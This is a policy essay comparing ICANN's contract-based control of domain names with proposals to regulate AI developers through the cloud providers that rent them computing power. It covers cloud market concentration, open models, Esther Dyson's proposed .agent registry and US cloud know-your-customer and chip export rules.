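# ICANN's Registry Agreements as a Model for Regulating AI Developers Through Cloud Providers

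## How ICANN governs domain names by contract, and the cloud equivalent

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a private nonprofit company in California that coordinates the top level of the domain name system. Computers use this system to turn a name such as wikipedia.org into a machine's numeric address. ICANN has no statutory powers and governs by contract. A company that wants to run a domain ending such as .shop signs a long agreement with ICANN, and some of the agreement's conditions end up binding people who have never heard of ICANN.

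Some AI policy researchers propose regulating AI developers in a similar way, through the cloud companies that rent them computing power. The best-known proposals use banks, airlines and telecoms companies as models. ICANN may be a closer model in some respects, because it applies its rules through private contracts and more than one company passes them on, but the comparison needs to be checked for each contract in the chain.

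### From the root zone to example.web

Suppose a person types example.web into a browser. The browser sends the name to a lookup server, usually one run by the person's internet provider. If the lookup server has no recent answer stored, it queries a root server to find .web. Root servers hold copies of the root zone, which is the master list of top-level domains. The entry for .web gives the addresses of the machines that handle names with that ending. Those machines direct the lookup server to the server that the holder of example.web has chosen, which supplies the website's numeric address.

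ICANN decides which top-level domains go into the root zone and who runs them. ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026) for .web, dated 22 July, designates Verisign, the American company that also runs .com, as the registry, or sole operator, of the domain. Verisign (2026) announced on the same day that .web had entered the root zone and that sales would begin later in the year. Domain Incite, a trade news site, reported that the plan was to sell first to trademark holders, then to people who already hold the matching .com name, and then to everyone else.

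Verisign may not sell example.web directly to the public. It must sell through registrars, which are companies that ICANN has accredited to sell domain names, and it must use the same contract with all of them. Each registrar has one contract with Verisign for access to .web and another with ICANN for its accreditation. The buyer, called the registrant, has a contract only with the registrar. ICANN shapes that contract too, because the accreditation agreement requires each registrar to include certain terms, such as the registrant's duty to give accurate contact details and correct them within seven days of any change.

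So ICANN reaches registrants without having a contract with them. The .web agreement even rules out any obligation by ICANN or Verisign to registrars or registrants. Conditions reach registrants through a flow-down clause, which obliges one company to put a stated condition into its own contracts with others. ICANN's contract with Verisign obliges Verisign to include a term in its contracts with registrars, and that term obliges registrars to ban malware, phishing and various other harmful activities in their contracts with registrants. The consequences for registrants who break the ban include suspension of the domain name.

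The number of domain names shows why ICANN works this way. Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026) gives the total at the end of June, including 179.1 million in .com and .net. Some registrations are in country domains such as .uk, which ICANN does not govern through registry agreements of this kind, but the rest still involve far more people than one nonprofit could sign up individually. Even with registries, ICANN mostly uses a standard contract. According to CADE's *ICANN approves standard contract for new domain operators in 2026 round*, all successful applicants in the current round will sign the same base agreement.

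### Why a registry accepts the terms

Verisign could have built servers for .web at any time, but ordinary users could not have reached them without an entry in the root zone, because lookup servers start from the root and would not have found .web there. ICANN offers this entry in exchange for Verisign's acceptance of its conditions. Under the .web agreement, ICANN must use commercially reasonable efforts to keep the root pointing at Verisign's servers. Verisign does not own .web, and if the agreement ends, its right to run the domain ends immediately and ICANN may transfer the domain to a successor.

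Klein (2002), in *ICANN and Internet Governance*, explained how a technical list can support something close to government. He took from the political theorist Robert Dahl four things that any system of rule needs: an authority, laws, sanctions and a defined jurisdiction. Internet traffic has no central point where these could be applied, since packets travel between many independent networks by different paths. Domain names do have one, because a lookup for example.web has to give the same answer everywhere, which requires a single authoritative list. Whoever keeps the list has the authority to make decisions, can turn them into laws by writing them into the contracts that come with a listing, and can punish people who disobey by deleting their listings, which Klein compared to banishment. The jurisdiction is everyone on the list.

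Klein also described flow-down, as a hypothetical. Network administrators would copy the central conditions into their agreements with their own users, and an administrator who failed to enforce them would lose its listing. The clause in the .web agreement is a more limited version that applies only as far down as the registrant.

Froomkin (2000) argues in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* that whoever can create and destroy entries in the domain name system also has "the power to attach conditions to the use of a domain name". By 2000, ICANN was already using this power to make registrants publish their addresses and telephone numbers and accept arbitration if a trademark holder anywhere in the world objected to their registration.

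Both accounts can make the control sound more physical than it is. Deleting a domain name does not disconnect the machine behind it. Anyone who knows the numeric address can still reach it, and Froomkin himself noted that the internet could function without domain names at all. ICANN also does not maintain the root zone itself. Verisign does, and it runs two of the 13 root servers, so the company that edits the master file is also a registry that depends on what the file contains. Other people can publish rival roots, and some have. BTW Media, a news site that has published a history of ICANN's founding, observes that a place in the common root has practical force because most networks and users consult it, with no police power behind it. ICANN's hold on registries comes from that shared habit, since a registry that left the common root on its own would lose its audience.

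### How ICANN came to hold the root

The US government gave ICANN this position. According to Froomkin, the government had gained control of the domain name system almost by accident, because it paid the contractors who ran it. By the late 1990s, attractive .com names were running short, trademark owners were fighting speculators over them, and foreign governments were uneasy about American control. In June 1998, the Commerce Department responded with a policy statement known as the White Paper, which called for a private nonprofit corporation to take over.

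The White Paper had no legal force, as BTW Media points out. It gave the new body four jobs: setting policy on blocks of numeric addresses, overseeing the root servers, setting policy on new top-level domains, and coordinating some technical parameters. Everything else had to be settled through agreements. ICANN filed its founding articles in California on 30 September 1998 and signed a memorandum of understanding with the department on 25 November.

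Network Solutions ran .com and handled changes to the root zone under an older government agreement. In November 1999 it signed agreements with ICANN and the US Department of Commerce. Under these, it recognised ICANN's authority over policy and became a registry under contract. Verisign bought Network Solutions the following year. Legal scholars, including Froomkin, disputed from the start whether the government could lawfully hand over its power in this way.

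Before ICANN signed its first registry contract, the government controlled the root, and Network Solutions and everyone else already depended on it. ICANN therefore never had to persuade registries that they needed it. A body that hoped to govern AI developers by contract would have to start with control of something they depend on about as much.

### What an AI developer rents

The candidate for a cloud equivalent is computing power. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, which adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. A single chip would take far too long, so developers split the work across thousands of specialised chips, called AI accelerators, which continually exchange results over very fast connections. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators, and customers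 whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Such data centres are expensive to build and get cheaper per unit as they grow, so developers often rent. They also rent to run finished models for large numbers of users, which takes a lot of computing power too.

The industry calls this kind of rental "infrastructure as a service." The cloud provider owns the chips and the network connecting them, and the developer runs its own software on them and pays for what it uses. The provider knows who is paying and has basic technical data on how its hardware is working, but it does not ordinarily look at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues' definition excludes paying to use someone else's finished model over the internet, which is a different business.

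Some AI developers do not rent computing power, or do so only nominally. In 2024 OpenAI had a close partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had one with Amazon and another with Google, while Meta mainly supplied itself. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute providers" for this reason. They want the same duties to apply when the provider and the AI developer are the same company, so that a developer cannot avoid them by classing its usage as internal. This is a sensible precaution, but there will not always be a rental contract through which to impose the rules. Much of the comparison with ICANN depends on how much control cloud providers have over developers, which is an open question.

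### Cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries

Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, in work from 2017 that Heim and colleagues cite, treat regulation as a relation among three parties: a regulator, a target whose behaviour the regulator wants to change, and an intermediary. They define a regulatory intermediary as any party, such as a company, that acts with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect the target's behaviour.

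In this scheme, the registrant is the target of the rule against phishing, and the registry and registrar are intermediaries. But the registry is also a target, because much of its agreement concerns its own conduct, such as how quickly its servers must respond. A cloud provider would likewise be both a target and an intermediary if it had to secure its own data centres and check on its customers.

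Heim and colleagues propose four roles for the provider:

- As a *securer*, it would help protect AI models, and the data behind them, against theft and attack.
- As a *record keeper*, it would hold high-level information on who used how much computing power, so that after an incident investigators could trace a system back to a real company or person.
- As a *verifier*, it would check customers' identities and some properties of their work, for instance whether a training run had passed the size at which a developer must report it.
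- As an *enforcer*, it would limit or cut off customers who broke the rules. Their examples include refusing to host an unlicensed model and disabling a system that had started to behave like a computer worm.

Their scheme treats reporting to the authorities separately, and a law could add it to any of these. They intend the scheme to supplement direct regulation of AI developers, which they criticize for relying on what developers report about themselves when developers have growing reasons to slant the results.

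Their precedents come from three industries. Airlines have to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, verify passengers' identities, and deny boarding in response to specified violations, which covers nearly all of the four roles. Banks keep records, verify identities, and act to stop illicit payments under international anti-money-laundering standards. The telecoms precedent is more limited, because some governments require communications companies to retain information on customers' activities for a fixed period, which involves record keeping but no enforcement.

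ICANN is missing from this list of precedents, and the comparison with it is an inference from ICANN's contracts and Heim and colleagues' proposal. The ICANN case has two features that the airline and bank cases lack. Governments impose duties on airlines and banks, by law or through standards they agree among themselves, whereas ICANN had to get its rules accepted in contracts. Airlines also deal directly with their passengers, while ICANN's conditions must pass through two other companies to reach a registrant. However, ICANN is a poor guide to what happens when a state compels a reluctant business, and banks remain the better precedent for that.

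### Two ways to match the parties

The cloud provider could take either of two places in ICANN's chain, and the choice produces quite different schemes.

In one cloud equivalent, the provider takes ICANN's role and AI developers take the role of registries. The provider sets conditions that a developer must accept to get chips, much as Verisign accepted ICANN's conditions to get .web into the root. The developer could then pass conditions on to businesses that build products with its models. This arrangement is attractive because the provider already has the chips developers need and can set rules without waiting for a legislature.

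In the alternative, cloud-as-registry, a government or standards body takes ICANN's place and the cloud provider takes the registry's. AI developers are downstream of the provider and have no contract with whoever wrote the rules.

| | Domain names | Cloud-as-ICANN | Cloud-as-registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the conditions | ICANN | Cloud provider | Government or standards body |
| Accepts them and passes them on | Registry, then registrar | AI developer | Cloud provider |
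| Receives them downstream | Registrant | AI developer's customers | AI developer |
| What the accepting party needs | An entry in the root zone | Computing power | Depends on what the rule-setter can withhold |

The bottom right-hand cell shows the main weakness of treating cloud providers as registries. A government has no root zone to offer a cloud provider, so it would have to bind the provider by law or find something else the provider wants. The analogy is also loose in the middle of the chain, where nobody fills the registrar's role unless the developer rents through a reseller. Registrars answer to ICANN directly as well as through the registry, so a close copy of ICANN's system might have the largest AI developers hold a licence directly from the government in addition to their contract with the provider.

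Cloud-as-registry is still the better default because it separates the body that writes the rules from the business that applies them, and the comparison uses it from here on unless noted. ICANN does not compete with Verisign for customers. A cloud provider in ICANN's place would write rules for its own customers, some of whom it competes with or has invested in, and each provider could write different rules. Cloud-as-registry also matches Heim and colleagues' arrangement, in which the provider sits between regulator and developer, so their four roles carry over unchanged. The rule-setter is a government or standards body, the gatekeeper is the cloud provider, and the downstream operator is the AI developer.

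## Testing whether cloud providers control access

Calling a cloud provider a gatekeeper assumes that an AI developer has nowhere else to go when the provider refuses it. For domain names the assumption is sound, because Verisign's servers for .web would have had almost no visitors without an entry in the root zone. Computing power is a harder case, and four questions help to test it:

- Is there one supplier or several?
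- Can the regulated party supply itself?
- Are there substitutes it could actually use?
- Does the supplier's control reach across borders?

Competition lawyers ask similar questions about "essential facilities" such as ports and railway terminals, but this list has no official standing. ACM Queue, a computing magazine, has published a shorter test of whether people have to run a technology cooperatively or "the physics allow for competition".

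### Why rival roots failed

The root zone has one supplier for a technical reason. The Internet Architecture Board, a group of engineers who oversee internet standards, explained in *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) that if there were several roots, two people with different internet providers could click the same link and reach different sites. The Board added that a company can still run private names inside its own network, but it has to fetch public names from the common root.

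Anyone with a few servers can set up a rival root, but getting people to use it is difficult, as New.net found in 2001 when it began selling names under endings that ICANN had not approved. ICANN pointed out that New.net's browser plug-in worked for websites but not for most e-mail, and that people without the plug-in had to reconfigure their computers to use New.net's root. New.net could promise that its root contained everything in ICANN's, but it could not stop another rival from selling the same names, and some names already overlapped.

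A business that bought one of these names would have reached only the customers who had changed their settings, and would have needed a .com name to reach everyone else. Because the rival root had so few users, businesses had little reason to buy names in it, and the resulting lack of sites gave users little reason to switch. ACM Queue pointed out that if the rival root had succeeded, copycats could have signed up other internet providers and sold the same names again, and customers would have had no way to tell the versions apart.

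The single root also survived partly because ICANN eventually offered what its rivals were selling, new top-level domains. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, blames the fights over rival roots entirely on ICANN's unwillingness to add such domains, and says the fights faded as ICANN began to add them. Even so, the root is about as strong a chokepoint as one could hope to find on the first three tests.

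### Country codes escape the contract

The root includes domains for every country, but ICANN's registry agreements do not cover all of them. Two-letter endings, such as .uk for the United Kingdom and .ai for Anguilla, belong to countries and territories. Jon Postel, the computer scientist who managed the root before ICANN existed, assigned most of them in the 1980s and 1990s without any contract like the one Verisign signed for .web. The managers of these domains already had their entries when ICANN arrived, so they did not need to accept conditions to get them. Governments had also begun to see the domains as national assets.

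Some managers have since exchanged letters with ICANN or signed short agreements with it, but they generally set their own rules on prices, eligibility and abuse. ICANN still handles changes to their entries in the root, so in principle it could threaten to remove one. It has been very reluctant to remove entries for political ends, and it refused when Ukraine's government asked it to remove Russia's .ru in 2022.

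A gatekeeper's best chance to impose conditions therefore comes before it grants access. Cloud providers have already missed this chance with the largest AI developers, which have multi-year contracts for computing power. New conditions would have to wait for a renewal or a new purchase, unless the contracts allowed changes or a law overrode them.

### How concentrated is the cloud?

Cloud computing has several large suppliers. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group for worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX had 3%, and Anthropic, Salesforce and CoreWeave had 2% each. The three leaders' combined share was 61%, down from 63% a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*,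 2025), while the market grew by 55% to $168 billion.

These figures are only a rough guide to AI, because they include companies that rent ordinary servers to store records or run websites. They also count Anthropic and OpenAI as sellers of cloud services, although both rent most of their own hardware. Ownership of AI chips is a better measure. According to the research group Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership became more concentrated over that period, even though the three biggest cloud providers have recently lost a little of the wider market.

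Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit. By that estimate, the remaining 29%, owned by companies outside the top five, was equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s, more than three times what OpenAI was using. Much of this capacity already had users, and some of it was in China or not yet installed. Still, rules that bound only the five largest owners would leave out enough hardware to supply a leading developer.

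Specialised AI clouds, which mostly rent out AI chips, hold part of that remainder and have grown very fast. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue rose from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. TensorWave is too small to appear in Synergy's published shares, yet it will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, according to Dina (2026) in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. That is almost a quarter of the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A rule that exempted clouds with a small market share could therefore miss a supplier of that size.

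### Renting from several clouds at once

OpenAI used to depend on one provider. Microsoft first invested in it in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The companies dropped that exclusivity in January 2025 but kept a clause that let only Microsoft's cloud offer OpenAI's programming interface, which other businesses use to build on its models. They dropped that clause too in April 2026. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, but OpenAI can serve all its products through any provider.

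OpenAI has spread its cloud purchases across several providers. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reported an analyst's estimates of about $300 billion in agreements with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $138 billion with Amazon and up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave. Most of the agreements run for five to eight years. OpenAI also sells through other companies' clouds, and Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, counted three new marketplaces in 2026.

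Anthropic has gone further in making its suppliers interchangeable. Its three main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX through 2029. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to its stock-market prospectus, the company had spent years building software to distribute work among different providers and four kinds of chip. The prospectus lists less dependence on any one supplier among the benefits.

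A single provider that tried to discipline either company could therefore lose the customer, but probably not quickly. Chips have been scarce, so a developer that lost a large data centre would struggle to replace it at short notice. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. Leaving a provider would also be very expensive for Anthropic, which has committed to minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts these at about $121 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for Microsoft.

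The SpaceX arrangement is looser. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and the termination could take effect before replacement capacity arrives. A cloud provider may therefore have real power over a leading developer for a few months at a time. This power is much weaker than ICANN's over a registry, because the developer can find another supplier given enough time.

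### Developers that own their data centres

A developer that owns its chips does not need a cloud provider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) distinguishes the chips that five leading developers own from the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but they use much of that capacity for other things, such as Google's cloud business and the systems that choose posts for Meta's users.

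SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, uses its own data centres and also rents capacity to others, including its AI rivals Anthropic and Google. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 but had still signed large deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A company can therefore do some of its work on its own chips and some on rented ones, and a rule that applied only to rented chips would give it a reason to move the regulated work onto its own.

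Anthropic is now trying to become a self-supplier, or at least to come closer to being one. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, outside partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the capacity. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. The prospectus cites dependence on competitors as a reason for the programme. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would no longer provide that part of Anthropic's supply, but a regulator could still act through Anthropic's landlords if its definition of a cloud provider covered them.

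Very few companies could afford to own the computing infrastructure they need. Anthropic has committed a total of between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure, and a new developer with ordinary funding would have to rent computing capacity.

### Open models and shrinking requirements

Rented data centres matter less once a developer publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers set in training. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model on their own computer, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A cloud provider can refuse to host the model but cannot stop people from running it themselves.

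How much people can do on a home computer depends on the model. Mark Datysgeld, commenting on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, wrote in February 2026 that existing open models could carry out a very wide range of legal and illegal tasks on a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory. He added that the bots then plaguing the internet were running on local copies of Chinese models. He gave no measurements for either claim. One of the models he mentioned, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has 397 billion weights and would need about 200 gigabytes even after heavy compression, more than twelve times what such a card holds. Small open models can therefore run entirely outside the cloud, but running the largest ones still requires expensive machines, and serving them to millions of users requires a data centre.

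The hardware requirement also falls every year, because researchers find ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if training a model takes 36,000 chips for three months, a developer could train an equally capable one in the same time with 6,000 chips a year later, 1,000 after two years and about 170 after three. The price of a given amount of chip performance also falls by roughly 30% a year, according to Epoch AI, so the cost of training would fall even faster. A training run that only a handful of cloud providers could host would soon be within reach of hundreds of smaller ones, or of a company with a modest server room.

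This calculation holds the model's ability fixed, but leading developers keep adding computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) distinguishes between absolute and relative ability. Falling requirements steadily weaken control over chips if the aim is to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed dangerous level. If the concern is instead the most capable models at a given time, a small number of companies will probably continue to make them for as long as extra computing power keeps improving models.

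They also describe a gap that exists even without any gain in efficiency. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a hundredth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. A specialised model of that size with a dangerous use could be trained with an order too small for a cloud provider to notice.

Nicholas Caputo (2025) wrote *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* when developers were reportedly disappointed with larger runs of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. He argued that if progress came from other methods, more companies could reach the frontier and rules aimed at the scale of pretraining would become less effective. The industry did adopt other methods, but the leaders' need for chips kept growing. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2025 and planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026. This growth addresses part of Caputo's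 concern, but it gives little indication of how cheaply a follower could catch up to last year's models.

### "AI has no root"

Several people who know ICANN well think the comparison fails here. Chris McElroy, a veteran of internet-governance working groups, wrote in CircleID that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, while "AI has no root", and asked whether that would make AI harder or easier to govern. Datysgeld answered that domain names had a technical chokepoint that AI is unlikely to have, because people can copy the weights of an openly released model, retrain them and run the result wherever they like. He accepted that governments could put pressure on computing supply, but thought this would mainly affect who could operate at scale through official channels.

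Charles Mok, a Stanford University researcher who has held several posts in ICANN's community, made a more political version of the argument in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* He concluded that ICANN could not be a model for governing AI because hardly anyone wants a single AI, whereas people once wanted a single internet for the whole world. He wrote that users want more choice and that most governments see a national AI industry as a way to protect their autonomy.

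Mok's point is relevant to the fourth test. Alibaba has 4% of the cloud market, and Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Huawei and Tencent have around 1% each, so Chinese providers have roughly a tenth in total. Regulators in Washington or Brussels have no obvious way to write terms into these providers' contracts with developers, although American export rules affect which chips the providers can buy. A country that wanted an AI industry free of foreign conditions would have good reason to build its own cloud. It would gain less by leaving the common DNS root, because a separate root cuts a country's users off from everyone else's domain names.

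The main reply is that several companies can together form a chokepoint. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. A large cluster is hard to hide, its owner can keep people out, and outsiders can measure its capacity. Few companies can build and run such clusters. If all their contracts included the same terms, a developer could not escape those terms by changing providers.

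They do not connect this argument to ICANN, but ICANN's registrars are a useful precedent. Many registrars compete to sell the same domain names, and a registrant who dislikes one can move to another. But the new registrar will impose the same basic conditions, because ICANN requires them of every registrar it accredits. Those conditions therefore bind registrants as they would if there were only one registrar.

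Registrars comply because a company without accreditation cannot register names directly in domains such as .com and .web. Cloud computing has no equivalent restriction, and a provider outside the scheme could profit from customers that the others refuse. Demand for chips is so high that it could do so with relatively few. The scheme would have to cover SpaceX, the specialised AI clouds and the developers that supply their own computing, and it would still not apply in countries that declined to join. Cloud providers could therefore control access fairly well for the largest training runs, which few sites can host, but poorly for anything that fits on a small cluster.

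### Esther Dyson's registry for AI agents

Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair from 1998 to 2000, has suggested using the domain name system itself. She describes her reaction to ICANN as a model for AI as "complicated". She thinks it provides useful infrastructure for registering names but is "pretty laissez-faire" as a regulator, leaving each registry to oversee who registrants are and what they do. This slightly understates what the contracts require, since ICANN makes registrars collect accurate contact details. But she is right that it seldom restricts who may hold a name. For example, anyone can buy a .org name, although many people assume these are reserved for nonprofits.

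Dyson proposes putting stricter rules in one registry. The Agent Community Foundation, which she advises, was preparing to ask ICANN for the right to run .agent, a new top-level domain for AI agents that deal with the public and can negotiate and act on someone's behalf. An agent's owner would register it under .agent and accept duties of transparency and liability, and the registry would check who was behind it, much as a bank checks its customers. Dyson would also require liability insurance, because she trusts the judgment of an insurer with money at risk more than that of a marketing firm.

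She reasons that threats of punishment do not deter software that people can copy or alter at will, so a person or organisation must be accountable for it, and a registration record can link the two. She also wants the rules to come from people who do not profit from the agents. Applications to ICANN were due on 12 August 2026, and she expected a decision in 2027. The foundation was seeking priority as a community body because it could not afford to outbid commercial applicants at auction. Hugging Face, Oracle and Alibaba Cloud had given their support, but OpenAI and the other best-known developers had not.

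ICANN would only grant the domain. The foundation would write and enforce the rules, in the way that .edu accepts only educational institutions. The foundation would control access only to .agent addresses. An agent that failed its checks could use a .com address or no domain name, so .agent does badly on the test of substitutes. It would work more like a quality mark, whose value depends on whether customers, payment companies and other agents come to insist on it. Dyson expects large business customers to rely on their own contracts and security checks, and presents the registry as one contribution among many.

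### The answers depend on the scale of use

Few sites can host a frontier training run, because its chips have to exchange results so quickly. Serving a finished model is easier to spread across data centres, because one user's question rarely depends on another's. Training and serving both take a lot of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. At Anthropic, less than a third of the computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

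Cloud providers have more control over deployment when they host a developer's model and sell access to it themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may then lack operational control over the chips running the model. The provider could cut off this access directly, though customers might be able to get the same model from another cloud.

| Test | Root zone | Frontier training | Large-scale deployment | Small-scale use |
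|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier or several? | One | A few with large enough clusters | Several big clouds and many specialised ones | Anyone who sells suitable hardware |
| Can the regulated party supply itself? | No | Google, Meta and SpaceX can; most others must rent | The same companies can; others can for part of their traffic | Yes |
| Are there usable substitutes? | No, because rival roots lack users | Other clouds, but rarely at short notice while chips are scarce | Other clouds, often under contracts already in place | Open models on a private computer |
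| Does control reach across borders? | Yes, but ICANN's registry agreements leave out most country codes | Only to providers that the rule-setter can bind, which leaves out most Chinese clouds | The same, and users can turn to services hosted abroad | Hardly at all |

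## Giving the cloud provider obligations to pass on

ICANN could make Verisign accept its conditions for .web because it could have kept .web out of the root zone. Nobody can withhold anything comparable from every cloud provider, because providers buy the land, electricity, network connections and chips they need from different companies in different countries.

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to a root entry, because most of them depend on American technology. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI start-up Inflection, to supply the best American chips only to companies that agree to minimum standards. This would be ICANN's bargain with chips in place of the root entry, although neither the proposal nor the paper draws on ICANN. A government could also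 set the providers' obligations by law or through its own purchasing contracts, or leave providers to agree on a code.

### Four ways to bind a provider

| | Statute or regulation | Chip export licence | Government purchasing contract | Industry code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Every provider within the country's jurisdiction | Data centres abroad that want the country's chips | Providers that sell to the government, usually only for that work | Providers that join |
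| How detailed can the conditions be? | Very, but the same text has to suit everyone | Very, and they can differ from site to site | Very | As detailed as the members will accept |
| How fast can they change? | Often years | Days for new shipments | At the next contract or amendment | As soon as members agree |
| What if a provider refuses? | Fines, court orders or prosecution | It gets no chips, or no more chips | It loses the government's business | It stays outside, perhaps with some bad publicity |

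A law is the only one of these options that doesn't depend on the provider giving something in return. It can also cover developers that own their data centres.

Export licences cover only chips that cross a border, so they don't apply to a chip that Amazon installs in Virginia. They are also strongest before delivery. ICANN can delete a root entry years after granting it, but as Egan and Heim point out, a government cannot take back an exported chip. It can only refuse the next shipment, which is still a serious threat to a provider that expects to replace its chips every few years.

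Government purchasing contracts already contain flow-down clauses, which contractors must pass on to their subcontractors. An American defence contractor that handles sensitive military information, for example, has to copy the Pentagon's cybersecurity clause into its subcontracts. Cloud companies that want federal customers also go through the FedRAMP approval programme, which has several hundred security requirements at its highest level. But these terms protect the government's own data. To regulate AI developers this way, an agency would have to make a provider change how it treats its other customers, and a provider with few government contracts could give them up instead.

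An industry code would be quick to start, but a provider could profit by staying out. Competing providers that agree to refuse a customer may also break competition law. For this reason, Egan and Heim want the US government to publish guidance on what providers may tell each other about risky customers.

### From the 2021 order to the Remote Access Security Act

The first American attempt to give cloud providers such obligations was a response to foreign hackers, who had been renting American servers and abandoning them before investigators could work out who they were. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. The order itself put no duty on providers. It appears to remain in force.

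President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a reporting duty to this plan. It directed Commerce to require providers to report any foreign customer who rented enough computing power to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose its own definition, the threshold was 10²⁶ calculations on one very large cluster. The order also directed Commerce to require the owners of such clusters to disclose their location and computing power. Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

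Commerce had combined the two sets of instructions in a regulation it proposed in January 2024. American providers would have had to collect and check each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and contact information, find out who really owned the account, and certify every year that their checks were working. They would have had 15 days to report a large training run. They would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks, and to stop dealing with resellers that did not. These reseller duties are a flow-down much like the one in the .web agreement, with the reseller in the registrar's place.

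The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final version, so the proposal is not binding. The 2021 order can still support the proposed identity checks, but the order that called for the training reports has been revoked.

One case illustrates the problem with resellers. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. American companies could not ship these chips to China without a licence. The university went through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology, so it was not Amazon's direct customer. Even at $2 an hour for each chip, the money would have paid for only eight H100s for about ten weeks.

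Export law did not forbid the rental. Commerce had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. By contrast, even a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country has needed a licence to receive advanced chips since November 2023. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, repeated this requirement in May 2026.

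In its last days, the Biden administration tried something closer to ICANN's method. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world and offered an easier route to data-centre companies approved as "validated end users". These companies would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, described the rule as a way to supply large clusters to those willing to accept safety and security conditions. Approved American companies would also have had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States, and no more than 7% in any one country outside a list of close allies.

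Under the rule, a cloud provider would have accepted a standard set of terms to get the chips it needed. This might have shown how well ICANN's bargain works with chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would address renting directly by giving Commerce explicit power to regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network, including through a cloud service. It covers only uses that the Secretary of Commerce determines could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, and Commerce would still have to write the regulations. The bill is therefore narrower than the ban on unlicensed access described in Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis*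 (2026). Its definition includes negligent access, which could give providers a reason to check their customers even before regulations specified how.

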